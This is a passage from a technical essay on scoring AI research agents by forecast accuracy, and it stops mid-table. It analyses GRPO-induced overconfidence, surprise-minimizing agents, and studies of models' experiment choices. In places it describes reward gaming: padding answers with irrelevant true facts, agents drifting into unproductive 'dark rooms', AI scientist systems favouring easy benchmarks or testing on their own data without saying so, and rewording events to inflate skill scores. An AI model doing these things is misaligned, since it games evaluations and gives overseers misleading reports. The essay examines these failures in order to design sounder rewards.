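To see why, suppose three attempts forecast C, whose true probability is 0.8, and report 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Report | Reward if the event occurs | Reward if it does not | Expected advantage without division | Expected advantage with division |
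|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

The honest report of 0.8 has the highest expected advantage until the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, which makes the overconfident report of 0.9 the best. The standard deviation of the three rewards is only 0.033 when the event occurs, but 0.131 when it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers therefore magnifies the small gain from overconfidence about four times as much as the large loss. The model is trained on an improper signal even though the reward itself is proper. The imbalance grows as the forecasts become more extreme, which pushes them to become more extreme still.

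Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". The model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With standard GRPO, it learned to answer 99% when the true probability was above 50% and 1% when it was below. PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division produced well-calibrated forecasts.

The researchers then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of real biological experiments. The model estimated the probability that reducing the activity of one gene would have a strong effect on a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29 with standard GRPO and no more than 0.04 with the other methods. When the researchers counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes", all the methods were right 67%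 or 68% of the time, so a developer who tracked only that figure would not have noticed that standard GRPO made the probabilities less reliable.

These experiments used the logarithmic score as the reward. Bereket and Leskovec's calculations show a similar bias for a Brier reward, but they did not train a model on one.

Overconfidence could also make obvious experiments more attractive. If an agent reports 99% on everything, its expected reward stays at 0.99 for A but falls from 0.84 to 0.80 for C and from 0.75 to 0.51 for B. Bereket and Leskovec's models answered fixed questions, so we can't tell from their experiments whether overconfidence would change an agent's choices. Removing the division restores calibration, but the agent still has an incentive to choose A.

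### The dark room problem

A similar problem came up earlier in theories of the brain. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation is −ln P, where P is the probability that the organism's model of the world gave it. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so an honest forecaster that minimizes its expected surprise also maximizes its expected logarithmic score.

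Critics of the free-energy principle objected that an animal that minimizes surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate about this objection as a conversation. Friston answers that surprise depends on what the organism's model leads it to expect. A dark room lowers the entropy of an animal's sensations, but an animal that expects light, food and company will find the room surprising and leave. Friston and colleagues point to cave-dwelling animals as organisms whose models fit dark rooms.

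Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that this answer gives the animal a reason to leave, but worry that it explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, the same kind of prediction could explain anything they do. Hunger isn't a sufficient explanation either, because a person lying in the dark could accurately predict their growing hunger. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply in *Curious Inferences* that an organism that minimizes prediction error over the long term will explore, because what it learns now helps it predict later. Sun and Firestone had already questioned whether this could explain everything people do, such as riding roller coasters for the thrill of being surprised.

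Neither answer helps much with a research agent that earns only an accuracy reward. Friston's answer applies only to an agent that expects a varied life and so finds monotony surprising, but an agent that runs experiment A a hundred times gets the results it predicted. The argument from long-term learning works if the agent will later face questions it can't avoid, but an agent that can always choose another obvious experiment never needs what it would have learned from a difficult one.

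### Agents trained to minimize surprise

Surprise-minimizing agents have shown both useful behavior and the dark room problem. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents without any reward for winning a game or completing a task. After each step, an agent received the reward

ln p(s)

where s is the state it has just reached and p(s) is the probability of that state under a statistical model fitted to the states seen so far in the same episode. The agent therefore earned more for reaching familiar states.

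An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise learned to play Tetris nearly perfectly. Blocks keep falling whatever the agent does, and they pile up in new patterns unless it clears rows. Agents trained in the same way learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. These environments are unstable, which means new things happen even if the agent does nothing. Berseth and colleagues warned that an agent in a static environment might find a trivial way to avoid surprise, and they expected poor results on most Atari games.

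Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) observed such trivial solutions in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*. They tested SMiRL in small simulated worlds with four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed color at random. The agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. Facing the wall kept the lights out of view without making the world more predictable, much as a research agent can choose a measurement that hardly varies. When an agent sought surprise instead, the random lights distracted it from exploring. A research agent with the same goal might choose experiment B.

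Fickinger and colleagues' remedy, Adversarial Surprise, has two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Explore policy gets more reward when the Control policy encounters more surprise during its turn, and the Control policy gets more reward when it encounters less. They define a dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest possible entropy. They proved that if every state has a dark room exactly T steps away, the competition between the policies brings the agent within T steps of every state.

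The agent visited all four rooms during training. It also scored higher than SMiRL and three other methods in three of four Atari games, although it was never trained on the game scores. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, where avoiding surprise largely means avoiding cars. The Control policy still sought predictable states, and in one simulated world it learned to lock a door to make it harder for Explore to surprise it. The agent explored more because Explore, which had the opposite goal, chose the situations that Control had to face.

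Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that this kind of competition can make training unstable (*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In their experiments, an agent trained to minimize surprise stood still in a static maze, while one trained to maximize surprise found the exit. In a world full of randomly moving butterflies, the minimizer caught them, which made its surroundings more predictable, and the maximizer avoided them. A research agent that can freely choose its experiments is more like the surprise-minimizing agent in the maze, because it can avoid surprise without solving anything.

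Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that switches between the two goals. Before each episode, it favors the goal that has moved the entropy of its experience furthest from what a randomly acting agent would produce. This agent found the exit in the maze and caught more than half of the butterflies on a large map. But on a map so crowded that even random movement caught many butterflies, it avoided them because that changed the entropy more. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and two other Atari games, control over entropy had little relation to the game score.

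## What research agents choose to test and how well they predict it

The examples so far were invented experiments with known probabilities. The *rTaste* study (Kanke, October 2026) records which real experiments language models propose when they can choose their own, and how well they predict the results. The study didn't reward agents for accurate forecasts, so it can show what they choose without that incentive and how much the choice affects their scores, but not whether they would game such a reward.

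### How the rTaste study worked

Kanke gave six models seven papers on language processing. The papers had appeared between 3 August and 24 September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for an agent to find and repeat. Each model worked on each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team. In a team, two copies of the model drafted experiments, a third criticized the drafts and a fourth decided on the final list. Kanke asked each researcher or team to propose five small experiments and told them that such an experiment is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance. One model's provider refused a request, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

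For each experiment, the agent registered an event, defined by one statistic and a threshold that the statistic had to pass. The agent committed to all five before stating a probability for each event and ranking the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Six judges, one from each model, then forecast the same events after reading only the paper and the registrations.

A separate model wrote and ran the code for each experiment, using one GPU for at most 45 minutes. Kanke then deleted the results and ran the code again on a fresh machine to determine whether the event occurred. Every proposal went through this process, including those the agents had ranked last, and 412 of the 415 produced a result. If the agents had run only their favorites, nobody would know how accurate their forecasts for the others were.

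Three models audited each result for soundness and research value, and two of them also searched for earlier work on the same question. By these judgments, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new.

### Obvious ideas and obvious outcomes

To identify obvious follow-ups, Kanke asked each of the six models to read a paper and list ten experiments it would do next. A proposal counted as an obvious follow-up if it matched anything on these lists, and 44% of proposals did. Obvious follow-ups made up 61% of the experiments written first in a set and 35% of those written fifth. One of the papers described a faster way to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. All eight agents built on the four larger models began by proposing the same check of that argument.

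A follow-up that many people would think of may still have an uncertain outcome, unlike experiment A. For example, many people might think of testing a new method on a second language without knowing whether it would work. The lists measure how readily an experiment comes to mind, but an accuracy reward depends on how predictable its result is.

The agents tended to prefer experiments that were more likely to succeed. The registered event occurred for 47% of the experiments they ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last. Outcomes are hardest to forecast when the success rate is near 50%, so someone who knew only these two rates would expect a Brier score of 0.249 on the first choices and a better score, 0.206, on the last. An accuracy reward would favor experiments with predictable outcomes, which these agents weren't looking for, because a near-certain failure earns as much as a near-certain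 success.

The models differed widely in what they proposed. The table's third column counts experiments that at least two of three reviewers considered both non-obvious and a step beyond the paper rather than a check of its claims.

| Proposing model | Obvious follow-ups | Non-obvious and beyond the paper | Events that used a confidence bound | Events that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 70 | 42 | 59 | 20% |
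| GPT-6 Luna | 38 of 70 | 13 | 10 | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 of 70 | 42 | 63 | 30% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 33 of 70 | 12 | 0 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 65 | 10 | 4 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 of 70 | 7 | 1 | 55% |

### How thresholds affect event rates

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is stricter than requiring only the measured value to pass. Among sound experiments, 96 of the 213 events with a threshold on the measured value occurred (45%), compared with 28 of the 125 events with a threshold on a confidence bound (22%).

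A stricter test can also be easier to predict. Suppose a new method's true improvement is 2.5 percentage points, the threshold is 2 points, and the measured improvement has a standard error of 1 point. The measured value will exceed 2 points about 69% of the time. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval will exceed 2 points only if the measured value is above 3.96, which happens about 7% of the time. An agent that knows these probabilities expects an accuracy reward of 0.79 from the plain threshold test and 0.93 from the confidence-interval test. Both tests use the same experiment and data, and the agent may have chosen the stricter one because it is better statistical practice.

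In Kanke's case of the 5-point and 8-point thresholds, the agents tested whether a language model's own prediction errors damage its output more than random errors of the same size. The event did not occur at the 8-point threshold, even though the evidence supported the claim. More generally, reviewers found informative evidence in half of the sound experiments whose event didn't occur, and most of it counted against the hypothesis. They judged 20% of the sound experiments whose event occurred to be inconclusive.

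### The same judge on different experiments

Because every judge forecast every experiment, Kanke's data show how much a judge's score depends on which model proposed the experiments. As a judge, GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.117 on the experiments it had proposed and 0.211 on those Claude Opus 5.5 had proposed. Greater ease in understanding its own proposals can't be the main reason, because Claude Opus 5.5 also scored better on GPT-6 Astra's experiments (0.134) than on its own (0.203).

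Most of the gap comes from the difference in event rates. GPT-6 Astra's events occurred 20% of the time, so a forecaster who gave each one a 20% chance would have scored 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. Claude Opus 5.5's events occurred 48% of the time, and a forecaster who gave each one a 48% chance would have scored 0.250. The GPT-6 Astra judge beat these scores by 0.043 and 0.039 respectively, so it showed about the same skill on both sets even though its raw scores were very different.

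Changing the experiments affected scores more than changing the judge. On the full set of experiments, the best judge scored 0.179 and the worst 0.216, a gap of 0.037. When each judge's scores were compared across the six models' experiments, the gap between its best and worst was 0.060 to 0.105, depending on the judge.

A low event rate helps only a forecaster who expects it, so an agent benefits from choosing unlikely events only if it knows they are unlikely. GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.193 and 0.185 as judges of GPT-6 Astra's experiments, both worse than always answering 20% would have scored.

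### Comparing each agent with its own event rate

The same adjustment changes how the proposing agents compare with one another. Kanke's paper doesn't include this comparison, so the last three columns below are newly calculated from its published figures. For each agent, the constant forecast is the rate b at which that agent's events occurred, which gives the forecast a Brier score of b(1 − b).

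| Agent | Event rate b | Agent's Brier score | Score of constant forecast | Improvement | Improvement in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.30 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.041 | 20% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.189 | 0.236 | 0.047 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.199 | 0.250 | 0.051 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.55 | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.026 | 10% |
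| GPT-6 Luna | 0.29 | 0.251 | 0.206 | −0.045 | −22% |

GPT-6 Astra has by far the best raw Brier score, and Claude Opus 5.5 is fourth. When the agents are ranked by how much they improve on the constant forecast, Claude Opus 5.5 is first and GPT-6 Astra is fourth. If that improvement is measured as a percentage of the constant forecast's score, GPT-6 Astra is first and the next three agents are almost level. The top four are close on both measures of improvement, and with at most 70 experiments per model, their order could easily be due to chance.

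Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Luna come last under all three methods. GPT-6 Luna's forecasts scored worse than always forecasting 29%, and slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, which would have scored 0.250. Its raw score is 0.029 worse than Claude Fable 5.1's, but the adjusted gap is 0.071 because Claude Fable 5.1's events were harder to forecast from their base rate.

The constant forecast benefits from hindsight because it uses event rates that nobody knew before the experiments ran. Kanke used a fairer baseline that gave each experiment the average event rate from the other six papers. It scored 0.240 over all the experiments, worse than the agents' 0.192. The agents therefore had some ability to forecast, but a fresh copy of the same model did about as well when given only the paper and registrations.

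The adjustment also wouldn't catch an agent that mixed obvious successes with obvious failures. Such an agent would score far higher than everyone in the table.

### Why low event rates don't show gaming

GPT-6 Astra proposed the fewest obvious follow-ups and, together with GPT-6.1 Sol, two-thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered non-obvious and beyond the paper. Its event rate was only 20% because it set demanding tests for less obvious ideas. On their own, that rate and its low Brier score could suggest that it chose events that were bound to fail, but a predictable outcome doesn't have to mean that an experiment is trivial.

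Event rates are also a poor guide to how informative an agent's experiments are. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had nearly the same event rate, and their experiments were sound about equally often. But reviewers found informative evidence in 74% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sound experiments and 38% of GPT-6 Luna's.

Language models made all these judgments, and Kanke had no human researchers for comparison. The auditors rated an experiment's value after seeing its result, and two of the three auditing models had also proposed experiments and written code for the study. To test the auditors, Kanke had another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms on the originals. They were less consistent in judging whether the code followed the registration, and the two models that searched for earlier work often disagreed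 about what counted as a close variant.

Each agent also worked on each paper only once, so how much its choices would vary between runs is unknown. The agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they lost nothing by ranking an informative experiment last. An agent with a limited budget, or one whose reward depended on its forecasts, might choose differently.

### Do AI scientist systems prefer easy benchmarks?

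Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested more directly whether automated researchers favor easy tests. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task for the study because a system might choose a well-known benchmark for its popularity rather than its ease. In the task, a program must work out the hidden rule that makes a sequence of colored shapes acceptable.

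The researchers made 20 datasets for this task, each slightly harder than the one before, with longer sequences, more symbols or a more complex rule. Each dataset had a random five-letter name, and the order of the list changed with every run. Each system had 2,000 runs, in which it chose four datasets for testing a new method. In half of them, it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which the researchers had made up so that easier datasets had higher scores.

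The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in 350 of the runs with scores and 308 of those without. The table groups its choices into five levels of difficulty. Choosing at random would put about 20% in each level.

| Difficulty | Without previous scores | With previous scores | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 47.1% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 17.9% | 16.4% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 22.6% | 11.5% | −11.1 |
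| Hard | 18.2% | 9.0% | −9.2 |
| Extreme | 23.3% | 15.9% | −7.4 |

Without the scores, the system had no way to tell which datasets were easy, so the even spread of its choices isn't evidence that it was unbiased. When it could see the scores, it chose easy datasets almost half the time. Luo and colleagues read this as a bias toward easier datasets, but the system may have favored high scores for another reason, such as treating them as a sign of a reliable benchmark. High previous scores are also harder to beat, so choosing those datasets would be a poor way to get a big improvement to report. The system also chose extreme datasets more often than hard ones, which a simple preference for ease wouldn't explain.

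Agent Laboratory showed no preference for any level of difficulty. It picked the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, and in 79.6% without the scores. The two systems therefore chose datasets differently on the same task, and neither had to forecast its results.

Luo and colleagues report that only The AI Scientist v2 favored easy benchmarks and that neither of the two systems they studied peeked at test data. To test for peeking, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so that no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Some accounts of the study overstate these findings. In a talk about it, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh answered yes to the question of whether the systems peek at test data, and the summary published with the talk says that they choose easy benchmarks.

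A few results did exceed these limits, but this was because the systems had tested their methods on part of the data or on a dataset they had made themselves, and their papers didn't always mention it. If a research agent could do this after registering a forecast, it could replace an uncertain test with an easy one. The registration therefore needs to name the exact data, and someone needs to check that the agent used them, which requires more than the final paper. A language model that looked for these and other flaws was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

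### How much of a score depends on the question

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, also estimated how much forecast scores depend on the questions. Seven models each forecast the same 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold after reading a briefing on each one. The question accounted for 85.2% of the variance in individual Brier scores, the model accounted for 0.5%, and the rest was residual.

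The question's share stayed between 83.1% and 90.2% when Jenkins and Cardei left out any one model. It was lower in two other sets of questions, at 77% and 61%, where the model's share was 3.2% and 7.5%. In those sets, the model that wrote the briefings had seen the outcomes, so the forecasters may have received unusually helpful evidence. Jenkins and Cardei caution that seven models are too few to estimate the model's share well. All seven were also advanced models from two companies, and a more varied group would probably have differed more.

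An agent couldn't exploit all of that 85.2%, because some of it is luck. Suppose every model gives every event an 80% chance, and this is correct. Every model then scores 0.04 on questions where the event occurs and 0.64 on questions where it doesn't. The analysis would attribute all of this variance to the questions, even though they were equally hard and nobody could have known which to avoid. An agent can benefit only from differences in difficulty that it can see in advance. Kanke's data are more useful here because they compare average scores over whole sets of experiments, where much of the luck cancels out.

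When two agents choose which questions to predict, a large difference between their questions can hide a small difference in their skill.

### Evidence from training

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on the accuracy of its forecasts about experiments it chose itself. Igoe and colleagues trained a model to forecast experiments, but the researchers chose the hypotheses. The agents in *FutureWorld* trained for eight days on predicting world events they couldn't influence, and they generally became more accurate. The claim that an accuracy reward would push a research agent toward obvious experiments therefore rests on the mathematics and on indirect evidence, including the question-answering models that gave empty answers when they were rewarded only for predicting whether they were right.

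The closest experiment is by Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. Before each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next, such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects. Success at the task earned 10 points. The agent also received a small reward at each step t,

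0.1 × (Φ(t) − Φ(t − 1))

where Φ(t) is the accuracy of its prediction at that step, from 0 to 1. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to 0.1 times the difference between the last accuracy and the first, so they can never contribute more than 0.1 points. A reward this small should hardly matter next to the 10 points for success.

Under standard GRPO, agents trained with the prediction reward almost never completed the tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model completed about 44% of them without the reward and 0.7% with it. The largest model fell from 45% to zero and the smallest from 18% to zero. By the end of training, the agents made perfect predictions but used all 50 steps of each attempt without finishing the task. Wang describes this as a dark room that the training process produced on its own.

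The cause was dividing by the group's standard deviation, which also made forecasts overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same task reward, so their total rewards differ only in the prediction reward. Suppose four failed attempts get 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 points for their predictions. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the training signal is as strong as if the differences had been large. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. When Wang tried this, the agent still collapsed.

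When Wang removed the division, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 53% of the tasks, which was not measurably different from the 58% it completed under the same method without a prediction reward. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the group's standard deviation, also avoided the collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same size, performance fell by about half but never to zero, which suggests that the complete collapse required a reward the agent could increase through its own behavior.

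These agents chose actions in a simulated house rather than scientific experiments, and their accuracy reward was a minor addition to a reward for useful work. Once Wang removed the division, the 10 points for success were enough to keep the agents working. An agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts would earn more from experiment A than from experiment C with or without the division, so removing it would probably not be enough.

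A model trained to write factual text similarly selects which claims to make. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that evidence supported. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but evaluators preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and some of its facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

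Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce this method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They gave the model a tenth of the original training and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. They call this reward hacking, because the reward gave credit for any claim supported by evidence, relevant or not. But excluding irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy of every method that produced long answers, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Models may therefore add safe, irrelevant facts for other reasons too, just as Kanke's agents proposed obvious follow-ups without being rewarded for it.

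Self-play also comes close to the missing experiment. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a single model writes short Python programs and then predicts what they will print. Running such a program is a very simple experiment, and the model chooses it. But the model's reward for writing a program is 1 − a, where a is the share of its predictions that are correct, so the reward is higher for programs that are harder to predict.

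A filter normally admitted programs to the training data only if they ran successfully and printed the same output twice. With the filter, the model's accuracy on separate test programs rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, the model filled the data with programs whose output depended on chance factors such as random ordering, and accuracy fell below 1%. Pu and colleagues found something like experiment B in a system that rewarded difficulty, but they didn't test what the model would write if the system rewarded predictable programs more.

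A direct test looks affordable. Proposing, coding and running each experiment cost Kanke about $3 with a single researcher, so 10,000 experiments would cost about $31,000, plus the computing needed to train the agent.

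## Scoring the agent against a reference forecaster

One remedy is to reward the agent only for what it adds to somebody else's forecast. A *reference forecaster* is a person, model or simple rule that forecasts the same registered event, and its probability r serves as the standard of comparison. In the four example experiments, r was the forecast of an informed outsider. If a developer collects such a forecast for every registration, the reward can be a *skill score*, which measures how much the agent improves on the reference. The simplest one subtracts the agent's Brier score from the reference forecaster's:

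difference score = (r − y)² − (q − y)²

For C, where the reference forecast is 0.5 and the agent's is 0.8, this gives 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 if the event occurs and 0.25 − 0.64 = −0.39 if it doesn't. The agent's expected score under its own forecast is therefore 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09.

More generally, a report of q on an event with probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the reference forecaster's is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Subtracting one from the other removes p(1 − p), the term that made obvious experiments attractive:

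expected difference score = (p − r)² − (q − p)²

The agent's report doesn't affect r, so the score is still strictly proper, and an honest agent expects (p − r)².

| Experiment | Belief p | Reference r | Expected accuracy reward | Expected difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0 |
| B, noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C, informative | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
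| D, peeked | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.240 |

For each r, the expected reward is still a U-shaped curve in p, as with any strictly proper score. But the bottom of the U is now at r, so certainty has a positive expected reward only when the reference forecaster doesn't share it. With 100 hours of computing, the agent would expect a total reward of 0 from a hundred experiments like A, 0 from fifty like B and 0.45 from five like C. In the training group with one attempt at each experiment, the advantage of C rises from −0.053 to +0.008, while those of A and B fall to −0.083. D has the largest advantage, at +0.158.

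These figures assume that the agent's belief is correct. If the true probability is t, an agent that honestly reports a mistaken belief p expects a score of (r − t)² − (p − t)², which is negative whenever p is further from t than r is.

*Beyond Brier* points out that subtracting the reference forecaster's score doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions. The subtraction shifts every forecaster's score on a question by the same amount. It matters when forecasters answer different questions, or when each attempt in a training group proposes its own experiment.

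### The logarithmic version

The same subtraction works with the logarithmic score. The agent earns ln(q/r) if the event occurs and ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't, so an honest agent expects

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the reference forecast from the agent's belief, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 for A and B, 0.193 for C and 0.637 for D. Every proper score has its own divergence, which for the Brier score is (p − r)².

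The two versions differ most when the reference forecaster is nearly certain. Suppose it gives an event a 0.1% chance and the agent correctly believes the chance is 5%. The reward is 0.0024 under the Brier version, a small fraction of the reward for C, and 0.148 under the logarithmic version, about three-quarters of the reward for C. The logarithmic version therefore better rewards an agent for finding a real chance of something most people had ruled out, but it also gives a larger reward for exploiting a reference forecaster whose extreme probabilities are unreliable.

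Which forecaster scores better can depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another proper score. A positive difference score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's forecasts are better for every purpose.

### Differences and ratios

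Weather forecasters usually state skill as a ratio,

1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (reference forecaster's Brier score)

which is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one that only matches the reference. For C, the expected Brier scores give 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. A developer might want to calculate this ratio for each experiment and use it as a reward:

1 − (q − y)² / (r − y)²

This reward is improper. Suppose the reference forecaster says 0.8 and the agent believes 0.6.

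| Agent's report | Reward if the event occurs | Reward if it does not | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, honest | −3.00 | 0.44 | −1.63 |
| 0.8, copied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.44 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.56 | 0.38 |

The best report is 0.96, although the agent thinks the event is less likely than the reference forecaster does. If the event occurs, the reference forecaster's squared error is only 0.04, and dividing by it multiplies the agent's error by 25. If the event doesn't occur, the reference forecaster's squared error is 0.64, and the agent's error is multiplied by about 1.6. The agent should therefore protect itself against the outcome that the reference forecaster thought likely. In general, its best report is

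q = p r² / [p r² + (1 − p)(1 − r)²]

which equals p only if r is 0.5 or the agent is certain.

The ratio also makes obvious experiments attractive again. On experiment A, where the agent and the reference forecaster both believe 0.99, the agent should report almost exactly 1. It then earns a reward of 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses about 0.02 in the remaining case, for an expected reward of 0.99, compared with only 0.36 on experiment C.

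A ratio is much safer if the developer averages both Brier scores over many questions before dividing, because no single outcome then has much effect on the denominator. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds examined a related measure that takes the square root of a Brier score. That measure isn't proper for a single question, but with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report was already very close to 70%.

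Someone other than the agent must also choose the questions. An agent that can write its own questions could register events that it knows are certain but that the reference forecaster puts at 99%. Its Brier score would be zero and its averaged ratio a perfect 1, although its difference score would be only 0.0001 per experiment.

Wheatcroft (2019) prefers the difference even on fixed questions (*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*). When two forecasters make equally large random errors on N numerical quantities, the difference in their mean squared errors is zero on average, as it should be, but the ratio averages −2/(N − 2), or −0.25 for ten forecasts. An agent also usually can't reach a ratio of 1, because nobody could have predicted every outcome with certainty. If the true probability in C is 0.8, even an agent that knows this gets only 0.36.

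The simplest comparison, which gives the agent a point for beating the reference forecaster and nothing otherwise, would also fail. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay note in *Kairosis* that a proper score stops being proper if rewards aren't proportional to it. If the reference forecast is 0.8 and the agent believes the probability is 0.6, the agent would expect to win 60% of the time by reporting 0.81, but only 40% of the time by reporting 0.6.

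### Skill without knowledge on two islands

The difference score removes the advantage of obvious experiments only if the reference forecaster also finds them obvious. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show what happens otherwise. They imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Each day's highest temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of α on the first island and −α on the second. The event to be forecast is a high above zero, and the best possible forecast is how often that happens on each island.

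Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of such forecasts and scored them against the base rate for both islands together, which is 50%. The forecasts had no skill, but their skill score rose steadily as the islands' climates grew further apart. With α = 1, for example, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A forecaster who always forecasts these probabilities has a Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, compared with 0.25 for the pooled base rate. The difference score is 0.116, which is more than an agent earns for investigating C.

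A research agent can create two such islands by rewording its events. If it words the events for half its obvious experiments so that they are almost certain to happen, and the other half so that they are almost certain not to, the pooled base rate is 50%. The agent then scores (0.99 − 0.5)² = 0.240 on each experiment, as much as it would by peeking.

The effect is also large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States, using a measure for yes-or-no forecasts that should give zero for random guessing. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they grouped places by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores.

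Hamill and Juras's first solution is to give each group its own base rate. Their second is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above each island's own median, though they caution that the new event may no longer answer the original question. For a research agent, someone else could set the threshold at the median gain of similar methods, so that the agent can't choose one that is sure to be passed or missed.

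They also advise checking, before using any skill score, that a forecaster with no skill scores zero. A developer could do this by registering a hundred obvious experiments, half of them worded as failures, and making the forecasts any reader would make. If the total is well above zero, the reference forecaster is too weak.

### Choosing the reference forecaster

A base rate for each class of experiment is easy to compute and check. But it needs enough past experiments in each class, and Hamill and Juras warn that small samples give unreliable base rates. A base rate computed from the same outcomes it is meant to predict will look too accurate, which makes the agent's skill look too low. The classes must also be narrow. If "comparisons of two models" is one class, an agent can still beat its base rate by choosing comparisons that will obviously succeed or obviously fail.

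Several forecasters can react to the details of a registration. The prediction platform Metaculus compares its users through the peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and it occurs. Their logarithmic scores are −0.693, −0.511 and −0.223, and their peer scores −33, −5 and +38. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so if everyone gives an obvious event 99%, they all get a peer score of zero.

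A research agent rarely has a human crowd available, but a fresh copy of the same model can read the registration and forecast the event using little compute. Comparing the agent's forecast with the copy's credits the agent for what it learned while preparing the experiment, not for what the model already knew. But the copy shares the model's blind spots. An ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several different models, is less likely to share them. The average of Kanke's six judges had a Brier score of 0.179, the same as the best single judge, and using the average doesn't require knowing in advance which judge will be best.

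The choice of reference forecaster makes a large difference in Kanke's data. Across all experiments, the agents' Brier score was 0.048 better than that of a base rate taken from the other papers and 0.006 better than a fresh copy's, but 0.013 worse than the ensemble's. The table shows each agent's average difference score against these three references, calculated from Kanke's published scores.

| Agent | Against its own event rate | Against a fresh copy | Against the ensemble |
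|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.040 | −0.003 | +0.013 |
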